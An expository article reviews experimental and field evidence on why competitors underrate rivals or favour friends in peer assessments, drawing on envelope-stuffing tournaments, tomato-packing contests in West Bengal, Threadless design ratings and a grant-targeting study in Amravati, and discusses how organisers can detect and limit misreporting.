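# Eliciting truthful peer assessments when peers compete for the same reward

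## Why competitors have a reason to misreport

A peer assessment is a score, ranking or nomination that one member of a group gives another. Organisers use peer assessments to allocate research grants, telescope time, course marks, film awards, promotions and small-business loans, and the assessors often want the reward themselves. In their survey *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms*, Olckers and Walsh (2022) call such arrangements peer mechanisms and include the election of a pope among them. An assessor who wants the reward can lose it by answering honestly.

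### What peers know

No instrument measures the quality of a film or research proposal, or a colleague's share of a team's work, the way a stopwatch times a 100-metre race. Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert (2024) point out in *Peer Evaluation Tournaments* that the people best able to judge such work are often the ones being judged.

Some of the best evidence that peers hold useful private knowledge comes from Amravati, India. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, asked owners of very small businesses to rank the members of their group of about five neighbours by how much each would gain from a 100-dollar grant. A lottery then gave grants to a third of the owners. The average monthly return on the money was 9.4 per cent, but it was between 24 and 30 per cent among owners the group had ranked in the top third. Masetto and Ubfal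 (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reran the analysis, found one minor coding error and confirmed the main conclusions. An outsider with good data could not have reconstructed the ranking. In an earlier version of the study, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020) trained a machine-learning model on the owners' personal, household and business records. The neighbours' ranking had a correlation of only 0.1 with the model's predictions, and it still helped to identify owners with high returns after the researchers controlled for those predictions.

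*Embedding peer interactions in business support programmes to generate information* (Awadey, Boudreau and Davies, 2026) reports that attempts to use data from support programmes to predict which small firms will succeed have been "largely futile", and examines peer rankings as an alternative. In Ghana, the researchers had entrepreneurs train together for four days and, about seven months later, hold 20-minute conversations in groups of six. The participants' rankings of one another then tracked real differences in education, firm size and profitability. As of March 2026, it was not yet known whether the rankings also predict growth.

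Peers do not always know much about each other. Olckers and Walsh cite a survey in Abidjan in which residents ranked their neighbours from poorest to richest. Many of the rankings were circular (A richer than B, B richer than C, C richer than A), and they were only weakly related to other measures of wealth, so preventing lies would not have improved them much.

### Stakes, lies and mistakes

A reporter is the person who gives an assessment, and the reporter's stake is what he or she gains or loses through the report's effect on who gets the reward. The owners in Amravati had no stake when they ranked one another's likely returns, because the researchers collected that ranking before they mentioned any link between reports and grants. The impressive figures above therefore describe peer knowledge when reporters had no stake.

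A misreport is an assessment that differs from what the reporter believes. Underrating means scoring a rival lower than the reporter believes they deserve, and favouritism means scoring a friend, relative or ally higher. Favouritism can tempt even someone who has no chance of winning. Where the rules allow self-scores, a reporter can also inflate their own.

All these definitions depend on the assessor's belief, which nobody else can see. Suppose a contestant gives her own entry 9 and her closest rival's 5, when a careful judge would have given them 7 and 8. The same scores could result from an honest error if she skimmed the rival's entry, from overconfidence if she sincerely overrates her own work, or from misreporting if she agrees with the judge but wants to win.

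The remedy for inaccurate scores depends on their cause. Careless errors tend to cancel out when several people score the same entry. Overconfidence mostly distorts self-scores, so an organiser can remove much of its effect by ignoring them. Neither remedy corrects the underrating of rivals. All of a strong contestant's rivals have the same reason to mark that contestant down, so adding more of them to the panel doesn't help. An organiser who punishes disagreement, assuming that one of two conflicting reporters must be lying, will also punish people who saw different things.

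### A contest with five contestants

Anna, Bo, Carla, David and Ellen compete for one prize. Each of them scores all five entries, including their own, from 0 to 10. The entry with the highest total wins, and the organiser breaks ties by lot. Dufwenberg and colleagues used this rule in a laboratory experiment in Gothenburg. Suppose the entries deserve 8, 7, 6, 5 and 3, and everyone can see this.

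| Contestant | Deserved score | Total if all are honest | Total if only Bo reports 10-0-0-0-0 | Total if everyone except Anna does | Total if everyone does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 40 | 32 | 8 | 10 |
| Bo | 7 | 35 | 38 | 17 | 10 |
| Carla | 6 | 30 | 24 | 16 | 10 |
| David | 5 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Ellen | 3 | 15 | 12 | 13 | 10 |

With honest reports, Anna collects five 8s and wins. If only Bo misreports, giving himself 10 and everyone else 0, his total rises by 3 and Anna's falls by 8, so he moves from five points behind her to six points ahead. Most of that change comes from lowering Anna's score. Bo can also beat her with less extreme scores. If he gives himself 10, Anna 5 and the other three honest scores, he finishes with 38 points to her 37, and either misreported score could pass for an honest difference of opinion.

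A lone cheat wins if their entry deserves less than 2.5 points below what the best rival's entry deserves. A cheat whose entry deserves *q* receives four honest scores and a 10, for a total of 4*q* + 10, while a rival whose entry deserves *r* keeps 4*r*. Carla can therefore win by cheating, with 34 points to 32, but David would lose with 30.

Every contestant can work this out. Reporting 10-0-0-0-0 never lowers a contestant's chance of winning, whatever the others report, and sometimes it decides the contest. If all five care only about the prize, they will all report this way and each will have 10 points. The organiser then draws lots, and Ellen has the same one-in-five chance as Anna, because the scores contain no information about quality. If Anna alone stays honest, she finishes last with 8 points, while Ellen has 13, including the 3 that Anna gave her.

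### How the reward changes the incentive

The gain from lying depends on the gap between the winner's and losers' pay and on how much the lie changes the odds of winning. Dugar and Kamei (2025), in *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*, model this for vegetable packers in West Bengal who competed in groups of three. Let *M* be the winner's pay, *m* the pay of each of the others, and *f* a packer's probability of winning. Marking rivals down a little further brings a gain of (*M* − *m*) times the resulting rise in *f*. In the model, the packer keeps lowering rivals' marks until that gain no longer exceeds the added discomfort of cheating. Each group in the main experiment shared 1,400 rupees, but the winner earned 200, 500 or 800 rupees more than each of the others, and a larger gap gave packers more reason to underrate their rivals.

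If there are two equal prizes, what matters is who finishes second and who finishes third. Carla no longer has to beat Anna, only Bo, and she can do that by giving a 0 to Bo alone, which cuts him to 28 points against her 30. David can now win too, because the 10-0-0-0-0 that left him short of a single prize puts him second. Extra places can therefore give more people something to gain from lying, even as they make the top contestant safer.

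Suppose instead that the organiser sets a quality threshold and gives a full prize to everyone who reaches 30 points, however many people that is. Bo now gains nothing by marking Anna down. David still gains by inflating his own score, because giving himself a 10 lifts his total from 25 to 30. If the organiser also drops self-scores and sets a suitable threshold in advance, no report can change the reporter's own result, which is the defining property of an impartial rule. However, with a threshold the organiser does not know beforehand how many prizes to fund.

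Each prize must also be a fixed size. If everyone above the bar splits one pot, Bo can increase a one-third share to a half by giving Carla a 0, which drops her to 24, below the bar. Olckers and Walsh report that participants behaved this way in a laboratory art contest run by Balietti and colleagues. When the winners split the prize, participants scored direct competitors lower than other peers. When every winner got the same prize and the number of winners was unlimited, they scored the two groups about the same.

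A piece rate, which pays people for their own output, removes the gain from hurting others. In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007), students in sessions of eight filled and addressed envelopes for half an hour, then counted and rated one another's work. Under the piece rate, a student earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. In the tournament, the top producer also got a 25-dollar bonus. If the reports count, a student who reports zero envelopes for all seven rivals is more likely to win the bonus, but earns no more under the piece rate. Under the piece rate, students were slightly generous to one another.

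Competitors for a single prize can still gain by misreporting when self-scores are dropped. In the example, the honest totals become 32, 28, 24, 20 and 12. If Bo gives everyone else a 0, Anna falls from 32 to 24 and he wins with 28. Olckers and Walsh make the same point with nominations. If two people tie for first place and one has nominated the other, the nominator can turn an even chance of winning into a certain win by withdrawing that nomination.

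Leaving out self-scores can distort the result even when everyone scores honestly. Suppose Anna marks generously and gives herself 9 and Bo 8. Bo marks strictly and gives Anna 6 and himself 5. Both think Anna's entry is better, but without the self-scores, Bo wins by 8 to 6.

Rankings limit misreporting somewhat more than scores do, because nobody can move one rival down a list without moving another up. The most effective lie puts close rivals at the bottom and distant ones at the top. In a laboratory game by Stelmakh and colleagues, which Olckers and Walsh describe, many participants instead reversed their true ranking, which did not help them and could help the people they needed to beat.

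### How researchers detect misreporting

Researchers can detect misreporting by comparing peers' assessments with a judgement of the same work by someone with no stake in the outcome. Carpenter and colleagues hired a letter carrier from the US Postal Service to count the envelopes and judge whether the post could deliver them. Dugar and Kamei had an expert with 14 years in the trade rate each basket of tomatoes and count its contents, and in the groups where peers did the judging, they kept his ratings secret from the packers. Underrating is the amount by which the peers' figures fall below the outsider's. Counts are better evidence of it than quality ratings because honest people can disagree about how well someone packed a basket but are unlikely to disagree about whether it holds 90 tomatoes or 100.

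A benchmark alone cannot separate lying from honest disagreement. The peers' ranking differed from the expert's in roughly 30 to 40 per cent of Dugar and Kamei's peer-judged groups, depending on the pay scheme, and some of those differences would surely have arisen even if every packer had been honest. The shortfall also grew with the pay gap, which is stronger evidence of lying because a larger bonus is unlikely to make people so much worse at judging tomatoes.

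The other method is to assign the stake at random. Hussam and colleagues told a random half of their groups that their reports would be used only for research, and the other half that the reports would help decide who got the grants. They then compared the rankings with facts such as income, assets and profits, which the owners had supplied before knowing that anyone would rank them. The correlation between reports and facts was on average 24 to 35 per cent lower when grants were at stake. Because the groups were assigned at random, ignorance and overconfidence should be equally common in both halves, so the stake probably caused the difference.

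This comparison gives an average and cannot show which individuals lied. It may also understate the lying because a stake could make some people take the exercise more seriously and report more accurately, as Hussam and colleagues note. Awadey and colleagues are now running a similar test in Ghana, with and without resources at stake.

Carpenter and colleagues combined the two methods. In one version of their tournament, students rated one another but the ratings did not affect anyone's pay. These ratings were still lower than the letter carrier's, though the difference was significant only at the 0.09 level. The researchers roughly calculate that this shortfall is 47 per cent of the one they found when ratings did affect pay, and they suggest that it may be an emotional, perhaps unconscious, response to competition. The estimate is uncertain, but it is a reason not to rely on a benchmark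 alone. With only the letter carrier's figures, they would have attributed the whole shortfall found when ratings affected pay to strategy.

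## How much people mark down their rivals

Competitors seldom give every rival a zero, as a contestant who cared only about winning would. Students competing for a 25-dollar bonus gave their rivals about a fifth less credit than an independent judge did. Vegetable packers in West Bengal marked their rivals down by 8 to 41 per cent, and by more when the winner earned much more than the losers. On a website for T-shirt designs, competitors were slightly generous to one another on average, but good designers marked each other harshly.

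### Envelopes and a 25-dollar bonus

Carpenter and colleagues ran 20 sessions with 160 students, five sessions under each of four pay schemes. Two of the schemes, a piece rate and a tournament, based pay only on an experimenter's count and quality rating. The other two used the same piece rate and tournament bonus but based pay on the average of eight assessments, the experimenter's and those of the seven rivals. Students assessed one another in every session, even when this didn't affect pay, and based each quality rating, from 0 to 1, on one envelope picked at random. A rival's adjusted output was the count multiplied by the quality rating. The two piece-rate schemes did not differ significantly, so the researchers pooled them.

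| Pay scheme | Envelopes per student (letter carrier's count) | Adjusted output, letter carrier | Adjusted output, rivals | Underrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 | None (0.6 too generous) |
| Tournament, rivals' assessments ignored | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 1.0 |
| Tournament, rivals' assessments count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 | 2.0 |

Rivals left out 21 per cent of the output that the letter carrier had credited when their assessments affected the reward. Fewer than half of the counts in those sessions were exactly right, compared with almost 80 per cent under the piece rate. Most lies were modest, though, and only nine of about 280 counts put a rival's output at zero.

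These figures come from the 2007 working paper. In their 2010 *American Economic Review* article, Carpenter and colleagues also conclude that people undermine one another more in tournaments, and that tournaments raise effort only when people cannot do this. Dufwenberg and colleagues describe the 2010 results as frequent underreporting by small amounts. They also note the article's suggestion that lowering a rival's figures causes psychological discomfort even when it costs no money. Some of that discomfort may be the fear of looking like a cheat.

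The underrating of 1.0 envelope in the middle row could not have earned anyone money. According to the paper's estimates, students in those sessions rated the quality of an equally productive rival about 0.10 too low, and the gap barely grew when the rival was ahead. When the ratings counted, the gap was about 0.19 for an equally productive rival and kept rising with the rival's lead. Strategic reporters would mark down the people most likely to beat them, so a roughly constant penalty for everyone who is level or ahead better fits the researchers' idea of an emotional response to competition.

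### Prize gaps and subjective criteria

Dugar and Kamei tested how much the size of the prize matters. Their main experiment had 540 packers in groups of three. Under the three pay schemes, the winner got 600 rupees and each loser 400, or 800 and 300, or 1,000 and 200. A day's work in the area paid roughly 400 to 600 rupees. Each packer had three minutes to fill a basket from a pile of 150 tomatoes, and the score was again the count multiplied by a quality rating. Packers worked one round under each of two schemes, with the order reversed for half of them, and then chose one of the two for a third round. Each packer's two rivals did the scoring in half of the groups, while only the expert did it in the rest, so that packers there could not underrate their rivals.

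Another 90 packers, all judged by rivals, worked under two schemes in which the total prize money rose with the gap between the winner's pay and the losers'. One paid 450 rupees to the winner and 300 to each loser, and the other paid 1,250 and 250.

The table shows how far the rivals' figures fell below the expert's, as a percentage of the expert's figure, in the two rounds before packers chose a scheme.

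| Pair of schemes | Winner's lead (rupees) | Tomatoes left out of the count | Quality points taken off (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and medium gap | 200 | 2.8 (3%) | 9.6 (11%) |
| | 500 | 6.8 (7%) | 19.6 (23%) |
| Small and large gap | 200 | 1.1 (1%) | 5.7 (7%) |
| | 800 | 4.4 (4%) | 20.5 (29%) |
| Medium and large gap | 500 | 7.3 (8%) | 8.4 (11%) |
| | 800 | 10.2 (10%) | 15.4 (23%) |
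| Gap and pot both grow | 150 | 2.3 (3%) | 8.8 (11%) |
| | 1,000 | 6.8 (6%) | 26.4 (37%) |

The paper's highest rate of quality underrating, 39.1 per cent, comes from comparing rivals' ratings under two pay schemes. Comparing the rivals' ratings with the expert's gives a rate of 37 per cent.

Within each pair, packers underrated more when the gap was wider, and only the difference in counts between the medium and large gaps could easily be due to chance. But the table doesn't support a fixed rate of underrating per rupee. With a 500-rupee gap, packers marked quality down by 20 points if their other scheme had a smaller gap and by 8 if it had a larger one. They heard about both schemes before they started, so they may have judged each gap against the other, or the groups may have differed to begin with.

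In *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2011), Harbring and Irlenbusch ran a laboratory game in which players could directly damage their rivals' results. Players did more damage when the gap in pay was larger and less when the instructions called it "sabotage", which suggests that people harm rivals more readily when they can avoid naming what they are doing.

A subjective rating offers that kind of cover. The packers' score was count times quality, so cutting either one by a tenth cut the rival's score by a tenth. A packer who cared only about winning had no reason to prefer one lie to the other, yet packers marked quality down by a larger percentage than count in every row of the table. Similarly, the students with the envelopes systematically undercounted only rivals who had produced more than they had, reporting a lead of four envelopes as about three. But they marked down quality even for rivals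 who had produced the same amount.

It is less certain that removing subjective ratings would reduce total underrating. Both experiments asked the same people for a count and a rating, so people who wanted to lie could choose whichever way felt more comfortable. If an organiser asked only for counts, some of these people might miscount more. A test would need separate groups, some reporting only counts and others only ratings.

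### What people do when they expect low marks

The students stuffed fewer envelopes when their rivals' assessments were going to count, even though the assessments came after the work. Adding a bonus to the piece rate raised output by 1.1 envelopes per student. When rivals' assessments also counted, output fell by 2.5 envelopes, to 1.4 below its level under the piece rate alone. Quality also fell slightly.

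Carpenter and colleagues attribute the drop in output to what students expected. In the sessions where rivals' assessments counted, only 60 per cent of students thought others would report their output correctly, compared with nearly everyone in the other sessions. Students who expected correct reports produced 4.7 more adjusted envelopes than those who didn't, and the drop disappeared after the researchers controlled for this expectation. Students who expected correct reports also undercounted their rivals' output by about 0.9 envelopes less than the others did.

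That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the drop, because the researchers assigned the pay schemes and only observed the expectations. They also asked about expectations at the end of the session, after the students had assessed one another. A student who had worked slowly, or had just undercounted seven people's work, might have reported expecting the same from them to justify their own behavior.

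The tomato packers' effort is harder to interpret. When only the expert judged, widening the gap from 200 to 800 rupees raised performance by 19 per cent, by his own assessment. When rivals judged, it rose by 3 per cent, which could be chance. This matches the envelopes, but the results for widening the gap from 200 to 500 rupees do not. That had no effect when only the expert judged, and raised performance by 9 per cent when rivals judged. The two kinds of group also worked in different months and came from different villages. Packers whom rivals judged did pack more tomatoes when the gap was wider, though often less carefully, so they had not given up.

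The packers' choice of pay scheme is much clearer evidence that they disliked rivals' judgements when a lot was at stake. Of the 270 packers judged only by the expert, all but one chose the wider of the two gaps for the last round. Among those judged by rivals, 43 per cent chose the small gap over the medium one, 77 per cent the medium over the large, and 91 per cent the small over the large. Differences between villages could hardly explain why nine in ten of the packers judged by rivals chose the small gap over the large one when nobody judged only by the expert did.

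Some packers accepted lower expected pay to avoid the wider gap. When the pot grew with the gap, 60 per cent chose the flat scheme, although a packer with a one-in-three chance of winning could expect 583 rupees under the steep scheme and 350 under the flat one. Losers received only 50 rupees less under the steep scheme. In the earlier rounds under the steep scheme, 73 per cent of groups had produced a ranking that differed from the expert's.

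Dugar and Kamei conclude that packers wanted to avoid being underrated. The packers never saw their individual marks, but they had handled their rivals' baskets and knew whether they had won, so they had reason to suspect underrating. In the main experiment, packers whose rivals had underrated them more under the wider gap were more likely to choose the narrower one. This estimate overstates how much the packers' own experience explains. It includes packers judged only by the expert, with their underrating set to zero, so it partly reflects the difference between the two kinds of group. Some packers may also have wanted to avoid the discomfort of marking others down.

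### Generous averages and harsh marks for strong rivals

Threadless, a company that prints T-shirts designed by its users, holds weekly contests in which users rate designs from 0 to 5 stars. The ratings are anonymous, and nobody sees a design's average until voting closes. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, analysed 38 million of these ratings, which about 75,000 designers gave to 154,000 designs over ten years. Most designers compete in some weeks and only vote in others, so the researchers could compare how the same person rated with and without a design in the contest, and how competitors and non-competitors rated the same design.

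On average, people gave their rivals 0.02 stars more because they were competing, and were 0.8 percentage points less likely to give them a zero. An organiser who looked only at these averages would miss the people who underrated their rivals.

The effect of competition depends on the skill of the rater and the rival, measured by the scores of their past designs. The estimates imply that competing makes almost no difference to the chance of a zero when both designers have an average skill of about 2.3 stars. It lowers the chance by about 2.5 percentage points if both are at 1.5 stars and raises it by about 2 points if both are at 3 stars. The largest reported increase is 6 points, for the most skilled pairs, but that figure rests on few observations and depends heavily on the assumption that the effect grows linearly with skill.

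In their model of the contest, strong designers have reason to target each other. An insincere zero takes four stars from a four-star design but only one from a one-star design, so it does more damage to a strong rival. It also helps every contestant except the target, including those who rated honestly. A strong contestant keeps more of this benefit than a weak one, who mostly improves other people's chances.

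The model does not explain the generosity, since a contestant gains nothing by raising a rival's score. Riedl and colleagues suggest that people who are lenient towards some members of the community find it easier to excuse their harshness towards others. Contestants may also be kind to designs with no chance of winning because doing so barely affects their own chances.

About three-quarters of designers rated their own designs, and 97 per cent of those ratings were five stars, while the average rating from other people was 1.8. Inflated self-ratings can offset underrating by others, leaving a design with an average that looks reasonable.

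Underrating rivals affected the results more than self-inflation did. Each design received nearly 250 ratings on average, so a five-star vote from its creator moved the average very little, and almost every design had one. The researchers calculated that removing self-inflation would have changed the winner in 1.4 per cent of contests, while removing underrating would have changed it in 12 per cent of all contests and 25 per cent of close ones. Threadless chose three to six designs a week from among the highest rated, so a different top score did not always mean that a different person was paid.

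Less skilled designers who had been underrated more were less likely to enter the next week's contest, by up to 16 per cent for each standard deviation of underrating, while the most skilled were 12 per cent more likely to enter. These are associations, so underrating may not have caused the differences. The designers could not see who had given them a zero.

A laboratory art contest shows how underrating rivals affects which work succeeds. In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) had 144 participants draw pictures on a computer and submit each one to an exhibition of their choice. In every round, each participant scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10 without knowing who had drawn them. Pictures with high scores went on display and earned money, either a fixed amount each or, in the competitive version, a share of one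 reward.

Competition made the pictures more varied and more innovative, but it also made reviewers agree less with one another. Balietti explained in The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair* that reviewers disagreed more because a considerable number of them marked down pictures competing with their own for the same exhibition.

The researchers recruited 620 outsiders online to rate the pictures. By these ratings, competition had not improved the average quality. It had caused reviewers to reject more good pictures, whereas reviewers with fixed rewards had accepted more weak ones. Balietti told Times Higher Education that the extra rejections were most likely due to reviewers strategically marking down pictures that would otherwise have succeeded.

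### Whether low marks are honest disagreement

Some of what looks like underrating may be a sincere difference of opinion. Competitors have just done the same task and may have stricter standards than an outsider such as a letter carrier or a man who has packed vegetables for 14 years.

The students undercounted systematically only for rivals who were ahead, and only when the count affected pay. Differences of opinion hardly explain this pattern, and careless counting would have produced errors in both directions and for everyone.

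Quality ratings need a different check, because a real decline in quality can look like underrating. When the pay gap grew from 200 to 800 rupees, packers' ratings of their rivals fell by 26 points. The expert's ratings also fell, by 11 points, because people had packed faster and less carefully. The other 15 points suggest underrating, since stricter standards alone would not make packers' ratings fall further below the expert's as the pay gap grew.

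The amount that rivals took off doubled from 9.6 points under the 200-rupee gap to 19.6 under the 500-rupee gap, although the expert saw hardly any difference in the quality of the baskets, scoring them 87.0 under the smaller gap and 85.7 under the larger. Packers may dislike hurried work more than the expert does, and so take off more points for the same decline in quality, but that can hardly explain the increase when quality declined so little.

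The Threadless data address the objection in another way, because they allow comparisons of the same people and the same designs. This rules out the explanations that competitors have higher standards in general or that the designs they rated were worse. Working on their own designs could still have made competitors more critical that week, but then they should have been harsher towards weak rivals too, whereas they were more lenient.

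Threadless also doubled its main prize from 500 to 1,000 dollars in 2005 and announced the change on the day it took effect. Over the next six months, competitors became 2.2 percentage points more likely to give a zero, relative to people who were only voting. A larger prize is no reason to like a rival's design less, so the increase suggests that some competitors were scoring strategically. However, competitors had been 3.7 points less likely than other voters to give a zero before the change, so on average they became less lenient but not harsher than the others. Threadless also began removing designs that averaged below 1.5 stars after 100 ratings that year, which made a zero more damaging and may explain some of the increase.

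The researchers use that removal rule to argue that inflated self-scores are also strategic. Before the rule, designers typically rated their own work when about 43 per cent of the votes were in. Afterwards they did so at about 25 per cent, early enough to help a design survive. This shows that they timed their votes strategically, but not that their scores were insincere, because designers who believed their work deserved five stars would also have hurried to save it.

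Sincere bias remains the best explanation for some of the low marks. When rivals' assessments had no effect on pay, the students in the envelope tournament did not systematically undercount one another's work, but they still rated its quality too low. They may have believed a competitor's handwriting was worse than it was. If so, a remedy that only made people report their beliefs would not raise those marks.

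## Favouring family and friends when a grant is at stake

Neighbours who report on one another may want to help relatives or friends as well as hold back rivals. In the Amravati experiment, putting a grant at stake made neighbours' reports less accurate, but it is less certain who gained from this. People ranked relatives and close friends higher than other neighbours even when nothing was at stake, and the estimates in the study's published appendix do not show that the grant increased this favouritism.

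### How the experiment worked

Hussam and colleagues recruited 1,345 business owners, one per household, from nine poor neighbourhoods on the edge of the city. Each household had a business with no more than 1,000 dollars of capital and no permanent paid staff, such as a grocery shop, a tailor's or a hair salon. The researchers put the owners into 274 groups, mostly of five near neighbours. Two-thirds of the owners had a relative or close friend in their group, and 87 per cent knew exactly which of the other members owned a motorcycle.

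Surveyors interviewed every owner about their household and business. They then invited one group at a time to a local hall, where each owner sat behind a screen with a surveyor and ranked everyone in the group, including themselves. Each owner received 20 lottery tickets. At the end of the session, a blindfolded group member drew one or two winners, who each got 6,000 rupees (about 100 dollars).

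The order of the questions, described in *Online Appendix for Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2021), limits what the experiment can show. After a practice question about education, every group judged who would gain most from a grant. The researchers then told half of the groups that the next four rankings would help decide the lottery, because the person ranked highest each time would get extra tickets. The other groups answered the same questions for research only. These four rankings covered two of three subjects (income, household assets and future profits).

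The researchers independently varied whether the grant was at stake and two other treatments. They let members see one another's rankings after each question in half of the groups, and paid members for truthful reports in half. When the grant was at stake, payments seemed to make reports more accurate, but showing members one another's rankings did not. The three treatments gave eight combinations with an average of only 34 groups in each, so comparisons between individual combinations are imprecise.

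### How well neighbours predicted returns

For the top-ranked third, the estimated monthly return is 24 per cent measured by profits and 30 per cent measured by household income. The corresponding estimates are 5 and 0 per cent for the middle third, and 3 and minus 7 per cent for the bottom third. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020) could not rule out that the grant had no effect on either of these lower groups.

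Much of this accuracy came from combining several people's opinions. In groups of five, a rating one step higher from a single neighbour was associated with 91 rupees more monthly profit from the grant. When the researchers averaged the ratings of all four neighbours, a one-step increase was associated with 673 rupees more. The average varies roughly half as much as a single rating, so one step is a bigger difference in the average, but that explains only part of the gap.

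The researchers also tested whether a statistical model could have replaced the neighbours. The model predicted each owner's return from the interview data, including education, a memory test, past profits and business capital. The coding error that Masetto and Ubfal found was in this comparison. The code put the variables in the wrong order, so it used the model's predictions for profits in place of its predictions for income. Hussam and colleagues published a correction in August 2023. The table gives the monthly return of the owners each method placed in the top third, calculated from the original and corrected estimates.

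| Method of choosing the top third | Income, original | Income, corrected | Profits, original | Profits, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer rankings alone | 30% | 30% | 24% | 24% |
| Interview data alone | 14% | 40% | 29% | 26% |
| Both together | 38% | 47% | 35% | 38% |

After the correction, interview data alone predict returns much better than peer rankings alone for income, reversing the original result, and slightly better for profits. Using both still predicts best, although for income the improvement over interview data alone could be chance. J-PAL's summary of the study, *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*, gives the uncorrected 14 per cent for interview data. The researchers' 2019 VoxDev column, *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India*, describes peers as far more effective than methods based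 on business characteristics, which the corrected figures do not support.

The advantage of interview data also depends on measuring income or profits in rupees. When the researchers used logarithms instead, which give less weight to the largest earners, interview data alone predicted almost nothing, while the combination still worked well. Besides, a lender who announced a formula based on profits and capital would give applicants a reason to misstate both, and the owners in Amravati had no such reason when they were interviewed.

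The main results also held when Masetto and Ubfal treated extreme values in different ways, used fewer statistical controls, or divided the owners into quarters instead of thirds. Neighbours were somewhat better at identifying men with high returns than women with high returns. Only 40 per cent of the ranked owners were women, however, so the estimates for them are less precise.

### What the stake did to accuracy

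Every group predicted returns before hearing of any stakes, so the researchers measured the effect of stakes on the rankings of income, assets and profits instead. They could check those rankings against the first interviews, but they could not check an individual prediction of returns because nobody can observe what one owner would have earned both with and without the grant.

With no grant at stake, an owner whom a neighbour ranked ten percentiles higher was on average 1.65 percentiles higher by their own account. With a grant at stake, this difference fell to 1.10 percentiles, a drop of 33 per cent. When a group's rankings were averaged, it fell from 2.55 to 1.87, a drop of 27 per cent. Averaging made the rankings more accurate both with and without the stake, but the drop in percentiles was no smaller. If the stake had only added random errors, averaging should have reduced the drop.

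These percentages are rough. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the 33 per cent loss runs from about 2 to 64 per cent, so the stake probably reduced accuracy, but the reduction could be small or large.

The benchmark is also imperfect. Income was the owner's own estimate for the past year, and "profits" meant the owner's forecast of monthly profits six months after receiving a grant. Surveyors checked that households had the motorcycles and sewing machines they listed, but the owners supplied the resale values. An honest neighbour could disagree with any of these figures, but such disagreements make the rankings look less accurate in both halves, so they do not explain the drop.

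The true stake was also small. The researchers gave the top-ranked person one extra ticket per question, or four at most, to keep the lottery close to random. In a group of five drawing for one grant, an extra ticket raises a person's chance of winning from 20 per cent to 20.8 per cent, worth about 48 rupees, or a third of a day's wage. The owners did not know how many tickets a top ranking would bring until all the rankings were over, and some may have thought it was worth much more. Accuracy might fall further if the rankings decided the grants outright.

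In the 2017 version of the study, Hussam and colleagues estimated that if the stake reduced the accuracy of predicted returns by a third, the monthly return of the top-ranked owners would fall from 22.5 to 14.8 per cent. The actual fall may be larger. Neighbours can see some of a household's assets, whereas who would make best use of a grant is a matter of opinion, and the tomato packers in West Bengal lowered their rivals' quality ratings by a larger percentage than their rivals' counts.

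### Who gained

Self-promotion cannot explain all of the lost accuracy, because the group averages became less accurate even though they excluded what owners said about themselves. In the 2017 version, having a grant at stake made people's rankings of themselves, their relatives and their closest friends between 31 and 58 per cent less accurate.

To find out who benefited when accuracy fell, the researchers estimated how many places higher, on a scale from 1 to 5, people ranked a relative or close friend than other group members. The table covers the groups that reported privately and were not paid for truthfulness.

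| Person ranked | Extra places, research only | Extra places, grant at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Closest friend in the group | 0.34 | 0.06 |

People favoured relatives in both halves of the experiment, and the difference in the size of that advantage (0.47 versus 0.32) could easily be chance. The advantage of close friends almost disappeared when the grant was at stake, which is less likely to be chance. Averaged across all groups, including the public and paid ones, the stake still lowered the advantage slightly for relatives and by more than half for friends.

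This conflicts with how the researchers and others have described the experiment. The VoxDev column says that people who could influence the grants did more to favour family and friends than those who could not, and J-PAL's summary also describes a distortion towards them under high stakes. One analysis in the 2017 version supports this for relatives, who moved up further when the grant was at stake. But that version's separate estimates for private, unpaid groups suggest the opposite, as do the published ones.

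Accuracy can fall even if relatives gain no extra places on average. People may have helped the wrong relatives, raising a poor cousin above a richer one. They may also have ranked strong neighbours lower, as competitors on Threadless did with strong designers. Close friends in the same group were competing for the same one or two grants, which might explain why they lost their advantage. The published estimates cannot separate these explanations.

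People who rank their relatives higher are not necessarily lying either. Someone who visits her sister's shop every day may sincerely think more of it than an outsider would. Masetto and Ubfal found clear favouritism towards relatives among men but only weak signs of it among women, who still ranked their close friends higher.

### Ranking the group or rating against the whole community

On the main subjects, owners ranked the members of their group and also said which fifth of the whole community each member belonged in. An owner could rate all five members in the top fifth but could not rank them all first, so Hussam and colleagues expected the community rating to be easier to inflate but also to contain more information.

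The community rating predicted returns better than the order within groups. Owners in the top third by community rating had the returns of 24 and 30 per cent described above, far ahead of the middle third. When the researchers used the order within groups instead, the top third earned 15 per cent by profits and 23 per cent by income, while the middle third earned 16 and 15 per cent. Some groups had several promising members and others had none, but an order within each group hides those differences because every list has a first and a last place.

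For income, assets and profits, the two methods were about equally accurate without a stake, and both were less accurate with one. Individual community ratings lost 35 per cent of their accuracy and individual orderings lost 31 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the experiment gives no clear evidence that forcing people to rank their neighbours keeps them honest.

That result may depend on how the researchers gave out the tickets. Under both methods, the extra ticket went to whoever came top within the group, so an owner could not help a friend by calling everyone excellent. If a lender instead funded everyone whose neighbours rated them in the top fifth of the community, members could help one another by praising everybody, and the community rating would probably lose more accuracy.

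### Asking people about each other's friendships

Someone who plans to favour a friend has a reason to hide the friendship, but other people in the group usually know about it. Hussam and colleagues asked each member to name every other member's closest peer in the group, and treated the person named most often as that member's closest friend. Economists call this cross-reporting. When nothing was at stake, people ranked the friend others had named about a third of a place higher, so the answers identified relationships that affected the rankings.

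An organiser could use such answers to give less weight to what friends say about each other. In a group of five, however, discarding a friend's report leaves three ratings, whose average predicted returns less well than the average of four. It was also easy to answer honestly in Amravati, where naming two people as friends had no consequences. If the organiser discarded friends' reports, a contestant could get rid of an honest report in a rival's favour by claiming that the rival and the person who gave it were close.

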